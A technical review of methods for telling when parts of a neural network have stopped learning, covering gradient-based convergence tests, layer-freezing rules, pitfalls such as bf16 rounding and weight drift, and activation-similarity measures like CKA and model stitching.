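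Statisticians were studying how to detect the end of progress in noisy optimization long before deep learning. In their picture, SGD with a constant learning rate has a transient phase, in which the weights approach a minimum, and a stationary phase, in which they fluctuate around it. Georg Pflug proposed a test in 1983 that uses successive gradients. In the form given by Chee and Toulis, it works as follows:

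1. At each step, take the dot product of the current minibatch gradient with the previous one.
2. Add it to a running sum.
3. After an initial waiting period, declare the stationary phase as soon as the sum is negative.

Far from the minimum, successive gradients mostly agree, so their dot product is positive. Why it becomes negative near the minimum is less obvious. Take a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With learning rate $\eta$, the expected product of two successive gradients is

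$$h^2\theta^2(1-\eta h) - \eta h\sigma^2.$$

The first term comes from the true gradients and is positive for any reasonable learning rate. The second term appears because noise in one gradient pushes the weight off course, and the next gradient pushes it back. Once the weight is fluctuating around the minimum, the second term is about twice as large as the first, and the average product is about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta h\sigma^2$. Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved the corresponding result for a broad class of bowl-shaped loss functions.

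So the idea behind the test is right on average. In a simulation, Chee and Toulis also found that the region where the sum tends to decrease matched the region where SGD fluctuates.

The average is hard to detect because it is tiny compared with the noise. In the one-weight example with $\eta h = 0.01$, the average product is $-0.005\sigma^2$, but individual products have a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2$. Averaging $n$ of them reduces this to $\sigma^2/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 160,000 steps before the average is two standard deviations below zero. The weight closes 1% of its remaining distance to the minimum at each step and arrives within a few hundred steps, so for most of the time in between, the sign of the sum is largely due to chance.

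Pesme and colleagues proved that the test is inadequate even for quadratic losses, the simplest case, and proposed a test based on distances instead. The original test can also fail when the learning rate is far too high. If each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, successive gradients point in opposite directions. Chee and Toulis note that the test then signals convergence almost immediately, even though the weights are diverging.

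Momentum complicates this test too. Under plain SGD, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the two weight updates divided by the squared learning rate. Momentum breaks this equivalence, so it is unclear which vectors to multiply. *Understanding and Detecting Convergence for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2020) adapts the test but warns that with high momentum the expected product can be positive even in the stationary phase.

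Other tests use a condition that has to hold once the weights are fluctuating without any overall change. After one step of plain SGD with minibatch gradient $g$, the squared length of the weight vector is

$$|\theta|^2 - 2\eta\,\theta\cdot g + \eta^2|g|^2.$$

If its average no longer changes, the last two terms cancel on average, so $2\,\theta\cdot g$ and $\eta|g|^2$ have the same mean. In 2018, Sho Yaida proposed a condition of this kind that allows for momentum. *Using Statistics to Automate Stochastic Optimization* (2019) replaces his direct comparison of the two averages with a statistical test that accounts for sampling error. In an image-classification experiment, the time at which the test triggered a cut in the learning rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 3.2 for Yaida's version, so a date from either test is uncertain by several passes.

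All of these tests assume that training reaches a stationary phase. Kunin and colleagues found that the weights of fully trained image classifiers can keep moving away from their earlier values, so a network may stop improving without reaching such a phase. The tests were also designed for a whole model. Dot products are sums over weights, so they are easy to compute for each layer, but a layer's sum has fewer terms to average out the noise, and updates to the other layers keep changing the loss that the layer is trained to minimize.

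### Levels and costs

| Rule | Level | Extra memory | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFreeze | Layer | One number per weight for the accumulated gradient | One addition per weight at each step |
| GradES | Matrix | One number per weight for the previous gradient | About 3% more computation |
| Displacement and path length | Any | One number per weight for the starting position, plus the path lengths | One sum over the updates at each step |
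| APF | Single weight | About three numbers per weight | 1.4% to 4.5% more computation |
| Pflug's test | Whole network | One number per weight for the previous gradient | One dot product per step |

These rules add little computing time, but their memory use can be a problem for large models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each extra number stored per weight takes another 14 gigabytes, and APF would need about 42 gigabytes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, APF added 142 megabytes for ResNet-18, or 8.5% of the memory used in training. The plain-norm version of GradES doesn't need to store gradients. Tracking a random sample of a layer's weights would usually be enough to estimate the layer's ratio of displacement to path length.

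The level also affects what someone can do with the result. Liu and colleagues froze whole layers, starting from the input end, because freezing a later layer doesn't save the work of passing gradients back through it while earlier layers are still training. Chen and colleagues wanted to send fewer numbers over a network connection, where leaving out even one weight reduces the amount sent.

The share of a network that these rules classify as settled can vary widely for reasons unrelated to learning. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on several GPUs, using four schedules for dividing up the computation. Without freezing, accuracy was between 54.6% and 54.8% under all four. But depending on the schedule, AutoFreeze froze an average of 24% to 77% of the weights, and APF froze an average of 29% to 58%. The schedule shouldn't change which parts of a model have settled,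 so most of that variation presumably comes from how the rules and their settings interact with the way each schedule splits up the model.

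## When weight movement misleads

All the rules in the previous section rely on weight movement to tell whether a part has settled. Better statistics would fix some of their faults, but weights can also stay still for reasons unrelated to learning, or keep moving long after the network's performance has stopped changing.

### Rounding

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning updates only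 a small subnetwork.

Later work traced much of this stillness to the number format. The models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A number between two of these values rounds to the nearer one. A weight that starts on a bf16 value therefore stays there unless it moves by more than half the gap to the next value. Half the gap is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size.

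Most training software keeps a master copy of the weights in fp32, a much finer 32-bit format, and the optimizer updates that copy. The software then rounds the master copy to bf16, and the network computes with the rounded weights. Small updates add up in the master copy, but a bf16 weight changes only when its master value crosses a rounding boundary.

At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which is typical for reinforcement learning, Adam moves a weight by about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per step if the gradients are steady. By the 1/256 rule, the bf16 value of a weight of 0.02 changes after the weight moves $0.02/256 = 7.8 \times 10^{-5}$, which takes 26 steps in one direction. This is an upper figure, because bf16 values near 0.02 are $1.22 \times 10^{-4}$ apart and a weight that starts on one of them has to move only half that, $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which takes 21 steps. Until then, a comparison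 of bf16 checkpoints shows no change, even though the optimizer has moved the weight in the same direction at every step. The bf16 value of a weight of 0.0005 would change at the first step.

Rounding makes large weights look more settled than small ones that receive identical updates. Anyone who uses a weight's size as a rough guide to its importance could therefore find a link between settling and importance that comes entirely from rounding.

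In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) fine-tuned five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps at this learning rate. About 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, while about 99% of the gradients were non-zero. Depending on the model, 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than 256 times the learning rate, which is roughly the size above which a single step is too small to change the stored value.

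The clearest evidence comes from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, who compared number formats within one reinforcement-learning run of a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Format | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---|
| fp32 (master copy) | 99.46% |
| fp16 (gaps 8 times finer than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The fp32 figure is no better as an estimate of how many weights are still learning. An fp32 weight counts as changed if it moves by about one part in ten million, and minibatch noise alone is enough to move it that far. A count of unchanged weights depends mostly on the tolerance, which is set here by the number format. Whole matrices are harder to misjudge in this way, since only 5% to 6% of the model's weight tensors (matrices and other blocks of weights) had no changed bf16 weights.

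Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement-learning runs in fp32. The resulting models performed identically, and the sparsity disappeared.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all parts of the models had similar shares of unchanged weights, except the normalization layers, which hardly changed at all. Rounding may also explain this exception. The scaling weights in these layers usually start at 1, and to round up to the next bf16 value, a weight would have to grow by half the gap between values, or 0.0039. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, that takes about 1,300 steps in one direction.

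### A competing explanation

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity but doesn't cause it. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, but neighboring bf16 values are closer together than that for weights below about 0.002, so their test could miss real changes. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to each weight and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

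These figures are lower than the 99% per step because they cover whole training runs, over which small changes add up. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share of unchanged weights gradually falls as reinforcement learning continues.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the optimizer keeps its running averages in fp32, so a steady push on a weight should eventually show up. In their account, the structure of the pretrained weights steers updates toward places where they disturb the model least, and rounding hides the tiny updates elsewhere. They give two main pieces of evidence:

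- They compared five models trained from the same starting weights with different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up 58% of those that changed in either, on average. Independent changes would give 43%.
- They rotated the weights of some layers in a way that left the network's function the same. In those layers, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to the level of chance.

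Rounding could still explain both results. The five models started from the same weights, so the same weights were small in all of them, and small weights cross a rounding boundary most easily. Rotation changes which weights are small. Zhu and colleagues themselves found that changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance. A better baseline would be the overlap expected among weights of similar size.

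The argument about steady pushes doesn't apply to noise. If a weight's updates point in random directions, it moves about the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 3,000 steps, that is $5.5 \times 10^{-5}$, less than the $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ needed to change the rounded value of a weight of 0.02. Rounding can therefore hide a weight's movement for an entire run if its updates mostly cancel out.

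Mukherjee and colleagues think updates cancel out more in reinforcement learning mainly because the model trains on text close to what it already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, whereas DPO, a preference-training method, left only about 7% unchanged when the data were unfamiliar to the model. Differences in learning rate could explain some of this gap. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, as both explanations predict.

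The unchanged weights probably moved a little, and not far enough to register. Calling them "untouched" goes too far.

### When rounding gets in the way of learning

The network computes with the rounded weights, so rounding can affect training as well as measurement. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning took more iterations in bf16 than in fp16 to reach the same score. They then rounded each weight up or down at random, with the odds depending on how close it was to each neighboring value, so even a small update had some chance of changing the rounded weight. This closed the gap. Weights that looked settled had been stuck because ordinary rounding was discarding useful updates.

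Without a master copy, updates too small to change the stored weights are permanently lost. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned the robot-control model π0.5 at a low learning rate, with most of its weights stored only in bf16. More than 99% of the updates to those weights had no effect. The training loss still fell to 0.25, compared with 0.19 for a run with an fp32 copy, so the problem was not obvious during training. But the model succeeded in only 5.1% of simulated task attempts, compared with 80.9% for the model trained with the copy. Both models were undertrained at this learning rate, and the gap was much smaller at the default rate (89.0% against 97.7%).

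A reader can check for rounding by comparing the fp32 master weights instead of the bf16 checkpoints. If only bf16 checkpoints exist, a weight that looks unchanged may have moved by up to about 1/256 of its value, so comparisons between groups should use weights of similar magnitude. The format of the optimizer's own weights is also worth checking, because Singh found that 9 of 12 open codebases for robot-control models had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bf16 without a master copy.

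### Learning-rate decay

A falling learning rate shrinks all movement, whatever each layer has or hasn't learned. For a network that has stopped improving under SGD with momentum, Kunin and colleagues derived the typical length of a step:

$$\|\delta\| \approx \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{S\,(1-\beta^2)}}$$

Here $S$ is the minibatch size, $\beta$ the momentum setting, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the gradient noise, and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ the sum of the curvatures in all directions. They resumed training of ResNet-18 with various learning rates, minibatch sizes and momentum settings. They estimated $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ from a single run, and the formula then accurately predicted the step lengths in the others. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the steps ten times shorter, and a minibatch four times larger halves them, even though the network has not settled any further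 in either case.

Learning-rate decay also makes rounding worse. In SmolVLA, another robot-control model that Singh tested, an update of 0.0001 is too small to change 12% of the bf16 weights in the part being trained, and an update of 0.00001 is too small to change at least 88% of them. A tenfold drop in the learning rate could therefore stop most of a layer's stored weights from changing, even if most of them were changing before.

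Dividing each weight update by the learning rate at that step shows whether the updates are shrinking because of the learning rate schedule. If the result stays level while the raw updates shrink, the schedule explains the decrease.

### Growing weights before a normalization layer

A normalization layer rescales its inputs to a standard spread. If all the weights that feed into it double, the layer divides by twice as much and its output stays the same. The output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so the gradient has no component along the vector. Doubling the vector's length also halves the gradient, because a step of a given length now turns the vector only half as far.

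Each plain SGD update is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector, and by Pythagoras's theorem it makes the vector slightly longer:

$$|w_{k+1}|^2 = |w_k|^2 + \eta^2|g_k|^2$$

As the vector grows, its updates shrink. With a learning rate of 0.1, a vector of length 10 and a gradient of length 0.4, the update has length 0.04 and turns the vector by 0.004 radians. If the same vector had length 20, the gradient would be 0.2, the update 0.02 and the turn 0.001 radians. The smaller updates make the layer appear to be settling, even though the loss depends on the vector's direction exactly as before. Adam would largely cancel the change in gradient size, so the updates would stay about the same length, but each would turn the vector half as far.

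Multiplying the length of the gradient by the length of the weight vector reveals the problem. The product is 4 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. If it stays steady while the updates shrink, the updates are shrinking because the weights are growing.

Weight decay limits the growth and can cause the opposite error. The vector's length levels off when decay removes as much as the updates add, at $\eta^2|g|^2 = 2\eta\lambda|w|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. Each step then turns the vector by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0001, this is about a quarter of a degree. The angle depends only on the settings, so it can't be used to tell whether the layer is still learning.

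### Dead, saturated and unused parts

Dead ReLU units stop changing because their gradients are zero, and saturated units have gradients close to zero. The sigmoid function, for example, maps any weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 at a sum of 0 but only 0.000045 at a sum of 10, so the gradients of the incoming weights are about 5,000 times smaller at 10. Under SGD, these weights almost stop moving even if the unit's output is badly wrong.

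Adam mostly compensates for small gradients, but not for extremely small ones, because its denominator includes a tiny constant, often $10^{-8}$. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that with a gradient of $10^{-12}$ and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the update would be about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, or 10,000 times smaller than usual.

With AdamW, a dead unit's weights keep moving because weight decay shrinks them. If the learning rate is 0.0003 and the decay setting is 0.1, they shrink by 0.003% at every step and reach 5% of their original size after 100,000 steps. This movement is steady and all in one direction, so a rule based on consistent progress would count the useless unit as still learning.

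Some weights barely move because few training examples use them. A language model's embedding table has one row for each token. Unless the model also uses the table to produce its outputs, a row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the minibatch, so the row for a rare token can look settled when it has hardly trained.

Dead units are always off, and saturated units are always near their limit. You can find both by running a large and varied set of inputs through the network and recording how often each unit switches on and how much its activation varies. For embedding rows, the check is to count how often each token has appeared since the previous checkpoint.

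### Weights that move after performance has settled

The opposite mistake is to treat movement as a sign of learning. In 2021, Kunin and colleagues kept training image classifiers that had already converged. The weights kept moving at a steady pace, and their squared distance from the starting point grew as $k^c$, where $k$ is the number of steps. An ordinary random walk has $c = 1$, while a larger $c$ means the network moves away faster than that and a smaller $c$ means it moves away more slowly.

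The motion comes from minibatch noise, and how far it carries the weights depends on curvature. In a steep direction, the gradient soon reverses each random push. In a flat direction, the gradient is so weak that the pushes accumulate. Under SGD with momentum, a displacement fades over roughly $(1-\beta)/(\eta h)$ steps, where $h$ is the curvature. With the settings Kunin and colleagues used for ResNet-18 (a learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9), this is 100 steps for a curvature of 10 but 100,000 steps for a curvature of 0.01. Ten passes through the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet images they used take only about 50,000 steps with minibatches of 256. The network therefore keeps drifting away along the flat directions for the whole experiment, with little effect on the loss.

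Momentum explains why the exponent can differ from 1. It makes each step resemble the last, so in flat directions the weights travel farther than in a random walk. In steep directions, they overshoot the minimum and swing back, which cancels earlier movement. With the settings above, Kunin and colleagues' formula gives a curvature of about 26 as the boundary between flat and steep directions. A higher learning rate lowers this boundary, so more directions oscillate. This is why raising the learning rate reduced the exponent even though it made each step longer.

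The theory assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the end of training and that the noise is proportional to the curvature. Kunin and colleagues admit these are strong assumptions. They tested only image classifiers trained with SGD. Language models trained with Adam may drift differently, and a learning-rate schedule that ends near zero would stop the drift anyway.

How far weights move is a poor guide to how much a network's behavior changes. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting while some small ones did, and three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting across runs. A measure of the change in the network's output probabilities on the digits explained 96%.

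Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints can show whether movement still matters. If the weights are only fluctuating inside a bowl-shaped region of the loss, the averaged network is usually closer to the bottom than any single checkpoint and should perform at least as well. If the network is still making progress, the average lags behind the latest checkpoint. To test a single layer, one can average only its weights and leave the rest at their latest values.

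## Comparing a layer's activations across training

Since weights can keep moving without affecting what a network does, many researchers compare a layer's activations instead. They run the same $n$ inputs through the network at two checkpoints and record the layer's activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. They subtract each column's mean so that a constant shift in a unit's activation doesn't count as a change.

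Subtracting one table of activations from the other would count any reordering, rotation or rescaling as a change. Similarity measures ignore some of these transformations, and they differ mainly in which ones.

### How the measures work

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each table, whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. It stays the same under any invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch and shear the activations. SVCCA (Raghu et al., 2017) keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance before applying CCA, because the low-variance directions are often noise.

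Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the one, $Q$, that brings the first table closest to the second:

$$\min_Q \|XQ - Y\|_F$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is the correlation between $XQ$ and $Y$.

CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks, skips the matching step. It compares how the two checkpoints arrange the inputs relative to each other. The common linear version is

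$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Rotating the activations or reordering the units leaves this score unchanged, and the denominator cancels any uniform scaling. Stretching the activations along a single direction does change the score.

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple layer, which is trained while the other layers stay frozen (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*). The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the later layers. If the two networks are checkpoints from the same run, the penalty shows whether an early version of a layer would work inside the later network. It doesn't include differences that the connecting layer can undo or that the later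 layers don't use.

The right measure depends on the purpose. If a layer's activations rotate during training, the next layer has to adjust its incoming weights to match. Someone who wants to freeze that layer and keep training the next one can ignore the rotation. But the rotation matters to someone who found a meaningful direction at one checkpoint and wants to use it at another, because the direction will have moved without changing CKA or Procrustes.

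### A layer can change and still score 0.9999

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. At a later checkpoint, the first direction responds to every input exactly as before. The second still has a standard deviation of 1, but its values have nothing to do with the old ones. Dividing the matrix products by the number of inputs gives

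$$\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X = \tfrac{1}{n}Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9999.$$

Suppose a layer's activations vary along two directions, the first with 100 times the variance of the second, and training replaces the second. Half of the layer's directions have changed, but CKA similarity barely drops because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so the first counts 10,000 times as much as the second. Procrustes weights directions by their variance, so the first counts 100 times as much, and CCA weights them equally.

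The SVCCA score depends on whether a 99% cutoff applies to variance or to singular values. The first direction explains 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance, so a cutoff on variance drops the second direction and gives a perfect score of 1. But the formula in Raghu and colleagues' appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The first direction accounts for only 10/11, or 91%, of that sum, so SVCCA keeps both directions and the score is 0.5.

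| Measure | Changes it ignores, apart from constant shifts | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | The same, unless stretching alters which directions pass the cutoff | 1 or 0.5 |
| Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, reordering of units, uniform scaling | 0.990 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, reordering of units, uniform scaling | 0.9999 |
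| Stitching | Whatever the connecting layer can undo or the later layers don't use | Depends on the task |

Each of these scores can be reasonable, depending on how the network uses the second direction. If that direction was noise, the layer has settled for practical purposes. If the network's answer depends on the direction's sign, the old layer is useless in the new network, and stitching would show accuracy no better than chance. We can't tell which is the case from a direction's variance.

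The example matters for language models because a few dimensions of their activations are often far larger than the rest. Suppose one unit in a 768-unit layer has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Training could replace the other 767 with unrelated units and CKA would still be 0.99999. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that oversized dimensions can distort similarity measures even when they have little influence on a model's behavior.

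Rescaling every unit to the same variance fixes the problem only if the large direction lines up with a single unit. If the two directions in the example are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the units, both units have a variance of 50.5, so rescaling them leaves CKA at 0.9999. A better check is to remove the largest direction from both tables and recompute the score, which drops to 0 in the example.

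Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA is sensitive to outliers, and that it is often easy to change the score a great deal without substantially changing how the network behaves. The score can therefore be misleadingly low or high. For example, Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, although the later layers could ignore the noise. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, a 2025 paper that proposes an alternative to CKA, notes that very few studies have tested CKA on representations whose structure is known in advance.

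### Too few inputs

Similarity scores also need enough inputs. If a layer has more units than there are inputs, some linear map will usually turn one table exactly into the other, even if both contain random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this makes CCA meaningless, along with any other measure that invertible linear maps don't change.

CKA gives a misleading score too, though less abruptly. For two tables of unrelated Gaussian noise with $p$ units and $n$ inputs, its value is about

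$$\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, this floor is 0.80, and lowering it to 0.01 takes about 400,000 inputs. Real activations usually vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the floor. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. A quick way to find the floor for a particular layer is to shuffle the rows of one table, so that each input's activations are paired with those of a different input, and recompute CKA.

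### What stitching adds

Stitching penalties are easier to interpret than CKA scores. A penalty of 3% means that accuracy falls by 3% when the other network's early layers are swapped in, but it is hard to say what loss of accuracy a drop in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 corresponds to.

CKA and stitching can also disagree. Bansal and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained with labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one that learned its representation without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Conversely, shuffling the positions of the pixels in a layer's output leaves CKA unchanged but can raise the stitching penalty, because a connecting layer that treats each position separately can't undo the shuffle.

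Bansal and colleagues used stitching to compare a ResNet-18 at different points in training. They connected its early layers after 40, 80 and 160 passes through CIFAR-10 to its later layers from pass 80. The early layers from pass 160 worked in the pass-80 network and improved it. Layers can therefore get better while staying compatible with earlier versions of the network. A symmetric score such as CKA would show only that the two versions differ.

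A connecting layer might do some of the learning. To check this, Bansal and colleagues connected untrained early layers to a trained network, and the penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers. The penalty was smaller when they replaced only the first layer or two, so a small penalty there is weak evidence that those layers have settled. The natural baseline for a layer's penalty is the penalty for the untrained version of the same layer.

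Within a single run, you can also plug the old layers directly into the later network, without a connecting layer. This is a much stricter test, because even a harmless rotation counts as a change. Stitching takes more computation than the other measures, because it requires training a connecting layer for every depth and pair of checkpoints.

### Evidence that input layers settle first

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input settled first in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one convolutional and one residual. They used SVCCA to compare the layers at many points in training with the layers of the same network at the end of training. The layers nearest the output didn't fit the pattern. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, showed a similar order. Bansal and colleagues also found, in their stitching experiment, that the earlier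 layers of ResNet-18 converged faster.

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, looked for the same order in language models. They ran the last training batch through every checkpoint of five Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they recorded what each attention and MLP component added to the residual stream, the model's running sum of activations. They then used linear CKA to compare these outputs with those from the final checkpoint.

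After 20% of training, the largest model had an average CKA score of 0.8 for its MLP components and 0.7 for its attention components. In the two smallest models, the averages were around 0.5. Earlier layers converged faster at every model size. The larger models converged faster overall mainly because their later layers converged sooner than those of the small models.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by this point, which seems too strong for scores of 0.7 and 0.8. Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Under the random-walk baseline, activations drift at random, equally in all directions and in proportion to the learning rate, and would score about 0.47 after 20% of training on that schedule. The smallest models score barely above that. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scores well above it, though a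 few very large directions that settled early could produce the same result.

Part of the difference between sizes might come from the weights. For each component, Diehl Martinez and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the matrix that writes to the residual stream, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses to a similar extent. They then classified components by whether their effective rank was high and whether their CKA had reached 0.45 by 10% of training. For attention, the correlation between the two classifications was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. For MLPs, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The perfect correlation in the smallest model is based on only six layers, and nobody has tested whether raising the effective rank would make a layer converge sooner.

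The same family of models looks less settled under a stricter measure. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary for each layer from its own activations. They go through a fixed set of texts and try to reconstruct each activation from a few dictionary entries. If the error is too large, they add that activation to the dictionary, labeled with the text and token it came from. The similarity of two layers is the number of labels their dictionaries share, divided by the number that appear in either.

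Leask and colleagues tested this score on five GPT-2 small models that differed only in their random seeds. For each layer of one model, the task was to find the layer at the same depth in another. ITDA identified the correct layer 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CKA and 50% for SVCCA. On the larger GPT-2 medium, the figures were 89%, 61% and 44%.

For Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, they then compared checkpoints taken every 10,000 steps with the last checkpoint. Only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1, in the last third of training. At the second-to-last checkpoint, similarity decreased with depth.

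This supports the order but not the idea that most layers settle early. But ITDA may be too strict. An activation enters the dictionary only if its error exceeds a threshold, and each addition affects later ones, so a small change near the threshold could spread. The threshold applies to the raw squared error, so an increase in the activations' size alone could also change the dictionary.

### Why the order can be partly an artifact

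A first layer often resembles its final version before training begins. Kornblith and colleagues compared a trained ten-layer convolutional network with an untrained one and found a CKA score slightly above 0.8 for the first layer. Counting a layer as settled once it scores at least 0.8 would therefore count this one as settled before any training.

The fraction of the gap to 1 that a layer has closed is more informative than its raw score. A first layer that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and a deep layer that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 have both closed half of their gaps, although the raw scores make the first layer look far more settled.

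Comparing activations also makes deeper layers look less settled, because their activations keep changing as long as any earlier layer does, even if their own weights have settled. To measure a layer's own change, one can give its old and final versions the same inputs, taken from the preceding layer of the final checkpoint, and compare their outputs. The CKA scores for Pythia don't separate changes in a layer's own weights from changes in its inputs.

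### Where input layers don't settle first

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared each layer's activations at many pairs of points in training, over as many as 4,000 passes through the data. They mostly used Adam with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so a falling learning rate can't explain any settling in those runs. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, all the layers went through long stretches of relative stability and moved from one stretch to the next at about the same times, whereas in ResNet-18 the timing differed between layers.

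Sharon and Dar attribute the synchrony to the strong effect of skip connections in vision transformers. These connections add a block's input to its output, so much of the representation passes from layer to layer unchanged. Having skip connections isn't enough to produce synchrony, because ResNet-18 also has them, as does Pythia, whose layers differed in timing. The choice of what to measure may contribute to the difference, because Diehl Martinez and colleagues recorded only what each component added. But the ITDA scores, which Leask and colleagues normally compute on the whole residual stream, also differed between layers.

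Sharon and Dar link the transitions to two points in training, when the network starts memorizing unusual or mislabeled images and when it fits the training data almost perfectly. The first link is weaker because they placed the first point by hand, partly by looking at the CKA plots.

ResNet-18's first layer contradicts the usual order more directly. Under Adam, the layer seemed close to settled but then moved back toward its random starting state. Once the network fitted its training data almost perfectly, the layer's representation became more like that starting state than like its state at the earlier point where the network did best on new images. This reversal happened only in sufficiently wide networks and not under plain SGD. It also disappeared when Sharon and Dar raised the small constant in Adam's denominator from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01, which largely turns off Adam's rescaling of gradients.

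CKA was high for this layer throughout, which alone could suggest that little had happened. Sharon and Dar also trained a simple classifier on the layer's activations at each checkpoint and measured how often two of these classifiers agreed. Agreement varied much more than CKA. It also showed that the return toward the random state was temporary, and that the layer could differ from its starting state again by the end of training.

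### When separately trained networks become alike

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla trained several convolutional networks on ImageNet from different random seeds. They measured the similarity of matching layers with Procrustes scores after each of the first ten passes through the data. Most of the similarity appeared within the first pass, long before accuracy leveled off. Some early layers became slightly less alike, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to untrained early layers already being close to a linear function of the image.

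They conclude that most of this convergence comes from similar data and architectures, not from the final solution to the task. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because a single pass through more than a million labeled images teaches a network a good deal about the task. Networks trained without labels showed the same early rise, which is better evidence.

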